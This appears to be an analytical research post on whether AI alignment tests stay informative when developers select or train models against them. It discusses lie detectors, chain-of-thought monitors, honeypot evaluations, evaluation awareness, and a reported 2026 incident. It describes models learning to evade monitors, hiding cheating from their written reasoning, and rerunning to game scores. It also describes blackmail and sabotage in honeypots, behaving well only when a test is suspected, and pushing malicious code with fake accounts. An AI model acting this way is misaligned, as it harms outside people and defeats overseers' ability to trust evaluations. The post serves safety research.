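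Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training adjusts the parameters to avoid the penalty, and by the third premise it can do so without making the model aligned. If every model learns to pass, passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the probability that a passing model is aligned falls back to 10 percent.

The 50 percent figure follows from the premises, because a developer who draws models at random ends up with a random sample of those that pass. The 10 percent figure is a judgement about how training will behave. The penalty might push a model towards good behaviour early in training, before it can hide anything. It might also change very little, if the rest of the training objective already strongly favours one kind of model.

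In experiments, models trained against a detector have sometimes learned to evade it and sometimes ended up mostly honest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research group FAR trained language models using a lie detector based on their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. When it caught more than about 80 percent, or when training kept the models close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25 percent of the time. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that checked its written reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in that reasoning. The monitor had no access to the model's actions, so hiding the cheating may have been easier than solving the tasks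 honestly.

Repeated selection tends to leave in place the problems that a test can't detect. These belong to the distribution gap, because fresh cases of the same kind would miss them too. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models made up of "beliefs", each with a test score and a separate real-world value. Models with higher test scores produced more copies in the next generation. When scores and values were unrelated, about a quarter of beliefs at the start were harmful but scored well, and selection raised this share to about 35 percent. The simulation greatly simplifies AI development, but it involved no training on the test.

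### Bad ideas and weak tests

The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the first two premises. If only one idea in 100 works and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds of alignment rise from 1:99 to 2:99. A model that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. That is about double the chance without selection, but the developer would still be badly mistaken to trust the result.

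Combining several tests can make up for the weakness of each one if their errors are independent. Seven such weak tests would raise the probability from 1 percent to 56 percent. In MacDermott's original example, a second independent test that is right 90 percent of the time would raise the probability from 50 to 90 percent.

But tests often miss the same misaligned models. Suppose half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, instead of one in ten. A model that passes both then has a 64 percent probability of being aligned. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that a safety assessment can be catastrophically wrong even if every piece of evidence is correct, because the assessors misjudge how correlated the uncertainties are. They expect this problem to grow as AI agents do more of the research, since copies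 of one model share weights and training data.

### Ideas that fail together

MacDermott's calculation also treats each idea as a separate draw with a known 10 percent chance of working, but whether one idea works may be correlated with whether the others do. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case two ideas in ten work, or hard, in which case none do. The average is still one in ten, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

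If the developer keeps drawing new models until one passes, however, the probability that it is aligned falls to about 35 percent. This is because the developer eventually gets a passing model even if alignment is hard, and every passing model is then misaligned. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the probability is only 21 percent, because nine failures are evidence that alignment is hard. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also report how many models failed first, even if each new model started from scratch.

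*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares repeated tweaking to the statistical problem of multiple comparisons. Millidge suggests examining models more strictly the more rounds of fine-tuning they have had. Millidge also suggests keeping some data or detectors out of training entirely and abandoning the whole process if any of them reveals a problem.

The ideas in a real search can be very similar. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. For one behaviour, power seeking, 95 percent of the methods used the same general approach. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, the researchers gave five agents five different starting ideas from human experts, but the extra variety disappeared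 within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, the methods were about as concentrated as if 92 percent came from one family and the rest from another. The agents may have converged because that family worked best, but if it has a hidden flaw, most of their methods probably share it.

### Learning from each failure

Real developers study why the last model failed and change something in response, rather than drawing their next idea at random. The invented numbers below show how this can affect results.

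Suppose a developer starts with 100 models that fit MacDermott's premises, but revises the training of those that fail instead of discarding them. Each round of revision gets a fifth of the remaining failures to pass, without changing whether any model is aligned:

| Rounds of revision | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
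| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 9.2 | 25.2 | 27% |
| 3 | 9.5 | 48.5 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 81.3 | 11% |

After ten rounds, the result is almost as bad as if the developer had trained directly on the test, even though the test score was never part of the training objective.

This example assumes that no revision fixes the underlying problem. Suppose instead that the developer continues until every model passes, and that a share *q* of the 81 misaligned models that failed at first become aligned. Then 10 + 81*q* of the 100 models end up aligned, which is 18 models if *q* is 0.1 and 83 if *q* is 0.9. Guided search does better than random drawing once *q* is above about 0.5, and it doesn't discard the models that fail. The comparison therefore depends on whether developers' repairs address the causes of misalignment or only its symptoms, which the test results alone can't show.

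Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how guided search works in practice, using agents that saw scores on safety benchmarks but never the test examples. Typically, five agents worked in parallel, read each other's results and tried about 150 methods for each kind of bad behaviour.

In one experiment, the researchers scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other. The researchers then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 percent of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But on tests the teams had not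 been working towards, the winning methods changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale.

The agents therefore needed only scores to find methods that worked on one benchmark and almost no others. The other benchmarks were different tests, not new cases from the same source, so these results can't separate adaptive overfitting from distribution shift.

The agents did much better when the researchers scored them on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. This supports using guided search if the target is broad enough.

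The last part of the search may still have added little. The researchers ran an automated audit of four methods for each of two behaviours, with scores from 1 to 10 and higher scores meaning worse behaviour:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top method on the leaderboard performed almost the same in the audit as those in the middle. Some of its lead on the benchmarks may have come from luck or from fitting to those benchmarks, but four methods per behaviour are too few to tell whether real progress had stopped or only slowed.

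A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent reran the same model in the hope of a higher score. Repeated tries like these would make MacDermott's selection procedure much less reliable. If the test's errors were pure chance and the developer gave each model up to five tries, a model that passed would have only a 21 percent chance of being aligned.

### Which signals to hold back

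No developer can keep every measure of good behaviour out of training. Companies already train models on ratings from human or AI judges, which are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for alignment. Developers therefore have to decide which proxies to train on and which to reserve for testing.

Holding a proxy back is not always the better choice. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule says:

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

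Training on a proxy usually makes it easier for misaligned models to pass, which lowers the ratio on the right. But it may also produce more aligned models, which raises the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, the ratio is 9 and the base rate is 10 percent. If training on the test reduced the ratio to 3 but raised the base rate to 30 percent, a passing model would have a 56 percent chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50 percent from selection alone. If training made the test useless, the base rate would have to exceed 50 percent for training to beat selection alone.

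In MacDermott's example, only 18 percent of models pass, so a developer who can afford only three large training runs has a 55 percent chance of getting no model that passes. Such a developer may care more about improving the first attempt than about keeping the test informative.

Some researchers think developers should never train a model on the tools that reveal how it reached its answer. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi argues that developers should train only on the final output. Zvi's reason is that a model trained on a technique for detecting misbehaviour learns to defeat it, so developers lose the technique when they most need it.

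*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more permissive. It tentatively recommends training on some proxies and reserving others, while considering whether the two groups fail in the same cases. One example uses probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity. A developer could train against a fixed probe and then build a new one to test the finished model, and the new probe would probably still work reasonably well. If the developer instead kept retraining the first probe during training, the model might learn to represent its behaviour in ways that no probe can easily read.

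Bronson Schoen objects that a detector is only useful for this purpose if it is truly held out. If a developer trains a model against a detector and the detector stops finding misbehaviour, the obvious possibility is that the model has learned to hide it. Schoen also worries that companies will assume a training method is safe until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour.

Developers who rely on a signal they reserved from training need to check that it stayed out, because it can be included by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors during the training of Claude Opus 4.6 exposed the model's written reasoning to the system that judged its behaviour. One of the errors also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

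### From rejecting a model to optimizing its score

Common practices fall between MacDermott's two extremes. The table runs roughly from the least to the most direct influence of a test on a model:

| Practice | What the test result determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a finished model and start again with an unrelated method | Whether the developer uses the model | MacDermott's random drawing |
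| Keep the best of several finished models | Which model the developer uses | The script that chose among ten checkpoints |
| Change the data mix or training method | How the developer trains the next model | The AI agents' search for better methods |
| Train on a general principle drawn from a failure | What the new training data teach | Teaching a model why a kind of deception is wrong |
| Write near-copies of failed test cases | Which situations the new training data cover | Training on scenarios that resemble a honeypot evaluation |
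| Optimize the score directly | How training adjusts the parameters | MacDermott's penalty for failing |

Choosing the model with the best test score adds the error from luck discussed earlier, but doesn't train any model to pass the test. Training on the test is more powerful because the test can be used to adjust every parameter, whereas a developer who only selects gets one result per finished model.

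The order does not reliably rank harm. A hundred and fifty rounds of changing the training method can fit a model to one benchmark more closely than a single patch for an observed failure. How much harm a patch does also depends on how the developer writes it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests describing each failure at several levels of generality and training on the principles that emerge, an approach it presents as less likely to teach concealment than simply penalising the behaviour. When a model cheats because a training task allows it, the developer can also repair the task or discard the transcripts with cheating.

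The same evaluation can fall at different points on the scale, depending on how developers respond to a failure. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of models such as GPT-6 Astra. The evaluation works much like MacDermott's selection test if developers respond to a block by abandoning the model and its training method, but it belongs near the bottom of the table if they write training examples to match the failed transcripts.

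## Does safety training aimed at one evaluation improve behaviour on others?

In experiments at Anthropic, training a model on close copies of a safety test improved its score on that test but not on a broader audit. Training it to give good advice about ethical dilemmas improved both. This is some of the most direct evidence that the benefits of safety training can transfer to other evaluations, although the researchers used the test's results to choose their training data. Evidence from released models is harder to interpret, because some of the better-behaved models also recognise more often that they are being tested.

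### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypot evaluations. In the first, a model reads emails showing that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. The second gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the third a chance to frame someone for crimes. Most of the experiments further trained Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models they were built from. Sonnet 4's violation rate averaged 22 percent across the three evaluations.

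The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. An AI judge then removed the transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens, lowered the violation rate only to 15 percent.

They then changed how the assistant explained itself. While generating the responses, they added instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans, then removed these instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the unethical option. Training on the best version lowered the violation rate to about 3 percent, and enlarging the dataset to 85 million tokens lowered it to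 about 1 percent.

But the models trained on honeypot-like scenarios did no better on an automated alignment assessment that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

### Training on advice

The most successful dataset contained conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disconnect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

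Claude wrote these conversations by drafting a request, revising it, drafting an answer and then rewriting the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values that the company wants Claude to have.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
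| Honeypot-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The advice dataset worked as well as the largest honeypot-like dataset with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment. Almost all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. Not revising the requests made little difference and gave a violation rate of 2 percent.

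### Training on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on its initial training, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its safety training was tied to the Claude character.

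They therefore trained base models on invented documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Few of the stories resembled the honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of documents that emphasised such stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than the 22 percent above because it covers only blackmail and these models had received only light training in conversation.

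The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Models first trained on the constitution documents still did better than a model without that training on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on a shorter version of the broader assessment. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations. Honeypot scores then improved slightly faster, although the model never had to use the tools.

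The researchers note that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why the methods work and can't say whether they would work equally well for other companies. They add that the methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, because a model could still learn to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The honeypots cover three situations and the broader assessment covers a finite list of problems, so neither can rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has also run simulations of four kinds of failure, including a model protecting another model or trying to shape an evaluation.

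### Could choosing the best dataset explain the gains?

Because Kutasov and colleagues chose between datasets by their honeypot results, some of the measured improvement probably comes from luck.

Luck can't explain most of it. Suppose the honeypots had 300 independent cases and training on a dataset left the true violation rate at 15 percent. The chance of seeing three or fewer violations (1 percent or less) would be about two in 10¹⁷, so even among a million such datasets, almost certainly none would score that low.

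The adaptive worst case is harder to exclude, but a large test would do it. Suppose the researchers tried 50 datasets in turn on 10,000 random cases and saw each violation rate to the nearest percentage point. The description-length argument gives a margin of 10.7 points for the last model, about half the fall from 22 to 1 percent. (Strictly, this guarantee fails if researchers also read the transcripts, and Kutasov and colleagues quote from theirs.)

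Small differences between the best datasets are much less reliable. If 40 datasets all had a true violation rate of 3 percent and their failures were independent, the lowest measured rate on 300 cases would average about 1.1 percent. Selection alone could therefore explain a difference between 3 and 1 percent on a test of that size. The effect of the final rewrite is too large to explain this way, since removing it raised the rate from about 1 to 19 percent.

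The honeypots also show less than the number of cases suggests. Anthropic described a closely related set of tests as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Thousands of variants can measure behaviour in those three scenarios precisely while revealing little about a fourth. Gallego's program optimizers had a similar problem with their three or so configurations. A researcher who tries many training datasets might find one that reduces blackmail, sabotage and framing but has little effect on how the model responds to other temptations.

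### What the broader assessment adds

The broader assessment is the best check on that possibility because it gave different results for the model trained on the large honeypot-like dataset and the model trained on the advice dataset, even though the two had scored about the same on the honeypots.

New honeypots written in the same way would probably not have revealed this difference, because the honeypot-like training covered that whole type of scenario. In the earlier sum, the adaptivity gap could have been close to zero while the distribution gap was large.

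The reported comparison on the broader assessment involved only a few models, including the original Sonnet 4, two trained on honeypot-like data and one trained on advice. With so few models, the best result is much less likely to be due to chance than in a search through many datasets, provided the assessment wasn't also used to guide that search.

The advice data were also closer to the honeypots than their format suggests. To generate them, the researchers first told Claude they were worried about a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, so the training targeted the same fault in a different setting. The result is evidence that training on advice carries over to actions, and the broader assessment suggests that it helped with other faults too.

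An AI judge might also give higher scores to responses in the style of its own model family, and Claude had written the training data. As a precaution against this kind of bias, Anthropic ran an additional audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used models from OpenAI and Google alongside Claude models as auditors and judges (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*).

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, on honeypot-like scenarios. When tested on about 52,000 prompts from the blackmail, sabotage and framing evaluations, the model took deceptive actions twice. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model, none of which were trained on the honeypot-like scenarios.

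This pattern matches the experiments, but the models also differ in size and in much of their other training. Sonnet 4.5's training as a whole did improve behaviour more widely. Its overall score for misaligned behaviour in the automated audit was more than 50 percent better than Sonnet 4's.

Sonnet 4.5 also commented more often on the possibility of being tested. In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it did so without prompting 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to evaluation in 58 percent of cases, up from 22 percent for Opus 4.1, and could not rule out that this partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. But when AISI asked the models directly to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. Its training may have made it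 raise the possibility more often without making it much better at telling the two apart.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. They identified patterns in its internal activity associated with fiction, fakery or testing, and suppressed them one at a time while the model responded to honeypots:

| Honeypot | Mentioned a test | Violation rate | Highest rate with a pattern suppressed | Sonnet 4's rate |
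|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios very similar to its training data | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing ten random patterns caused no violations on the first set, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. The 8–9 percent figure is the highest result from 14 patterns, so it exaggerates the typical effect. However, suppression may have removed only part of the model's awareness. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests but not all of it. The financial crimes result is the clearest sign of a real improvement, because the model rarely mentioned a test there and behaved well either way.

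Anthropic suspected that its safety training had increased this evaluation awareness, because it had expanded the training to cover behaviours similar to those in some of the tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also attributed the awareness mostly to alignment training. A model trained on thousands of staged dilemmas could learn to recognise staging as well as to behave ethically. If it learned to behave well only when a scene looks staged, it would pass the honeypot tests and still misbehave elsewhere.

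Changes inside the model are consistent with this explanation. On scenarios that resembled the training data, a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content increased more than any other between an early snapshot and the final model. But Anthropic did not report training a version of Sonnet 4.5 without such scenarios, so the link is unproven. More capable models might notice contrived situations regardless of their safety training.

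Haiku 4.5, the other released model trained on such scenarios, also showed clear signs of recognising tests. Anthropic decided not to publish the model's full honeypot results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations.

Test awareness also complicates the comparison with later models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned evaluations slightly less often than Sonnet 4.5, but that both could tell tests from real use when asked. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that Opus 4.6 mentions tests less than Opus 4.5 but can often recognise them without saying so. Some of the later models' advantage in unfamiliar situations could therefore come from awareness of being tested that they don't mention.

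### A similar result from OpenAI's models

Researchers found the same combination of better behaviour and greater awareness in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, after training them with deliberative alignment. This method trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Here the principles concerned scheming, or secretly working against the wishes of a developer or user. The researchers tested the models on scenarios unlike those used in training.

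The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that scheming fell about thirtyfold, but that the models' situational awareness increased during training. The research summary *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that covert actions persisted and that the improvement partly reflected the models' awareness of being evaluated. A thirtyfold fall is too large to dismiss as luck in choosing a model. But a model can still learn what tests in general look like, even when the test scenarios are kept out of training.

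Researchers can't measure this problem just by counting how often a model mentions a test. OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight and evaluation may not remain visible in a model's written reasoning as training continues.

### The July 2026 incident as an unplanned test

In July 2026, UK AISI tested models' hacking ability by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it left internet access on. According to its *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those 10 runs, out of its 43.

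In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

This was close to an ideal test of whether Mythos 5's safety training had generalized. Nobody had designed it as an alignment evaluation, so no earlier result from it could have influenced the model. But with only 43 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent.

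In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, an AI agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue.

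Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of additions. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25. Yet after about four additions, it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether an attack would be harmful and outside the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they would need details of that training to confirm it. Kutasov and colleagues had found that training a model on advice could improve its actions. But Mythos 5's behaviour shows that a model can answer well in conversation and still act badly, so a test that only asks questions can miss the bad actions.

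### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the behaviour was more than a single accident. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
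| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) almost never completed an attack. Sampling error can't explain the fall from 60 percent. But each model faced only 100 different challenges, so a model that scored zero could still have a small true success rate. For Opus 5.5, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate is 1 percent if its 300 runs were independent, and 3 percent if its three runs on each challenge always had the same outcome.

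A low rate can also have causes other than good alignment. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its main stated reason for stopping was practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also usually stopped for practical reasons. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more encouraging.

The newer Claude models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues so could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

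Looking only at runs in which a model expressed no suspicion would help, but it wouldn't settle the question. Suppose a newer model had 150 such runs and attacked in none of them. The upper limit on its attack rate in those runs would be about 2 percent, so stated suspicion could not explain most of the fall from 60 percent, though unstated awareness still could. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose, 45 percent of the time it said this was at least partly an alignment test, though the question may have prompted the idea.

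A model can suspect that a scenario is fake and still attack. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, yet it had the second-highest attack rate. Believing that nobody real could be harmed may have made it more willing to attack, whereas a model that suspects its alignment is being tested has a reason to behave well.

The newer models looked worse in the replays of the original incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, even though they answered that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never continued it. Preparations counted as continuing the attack, and every model started from a record in which the attack was already under way. A model may be less likely to start an attack than to continue one that appears to be its own work.

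### Why a replay is no longer a fresh test

AISI published the incident on 4 August 2026. By 31 August, before the replays came out on 23 October, Anthropic had identified two alignment problems behind this and similar incidents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One was motivated reasoning, in which a model rationalises its plan as acceptable. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also described changes it had made over the previous month.

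Seeing the incident was like seeing a test result, and it could influence any Claude model still in training. Developers should fix the problems an incident reveals, but replaying it afterwards mainly shows whether they fixed the known failure. It shows much less about how often the model will fail in situations nobody has seen yet.

Publication also means that later models may read about the incident during their initial training and recognise a replay of it. The comparison also favours other models, because AISI chose to replay this run after Mythos 5 had behaved so badly in it. OpenAI's jailbreak tests have a similar bias, since they contain attacks that worked on its older models.

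The 100 new challenges avoid some of these problems. No developer could have trained on them before AISI wrote them, and Mythos 5's 60 percent rate shows that its original attack was not a one-off. But they test the same kind of attack, which Anthropic had known about since August. A low score from a newer Claude model could still reflect a fix for that one failure, like the training that brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero.
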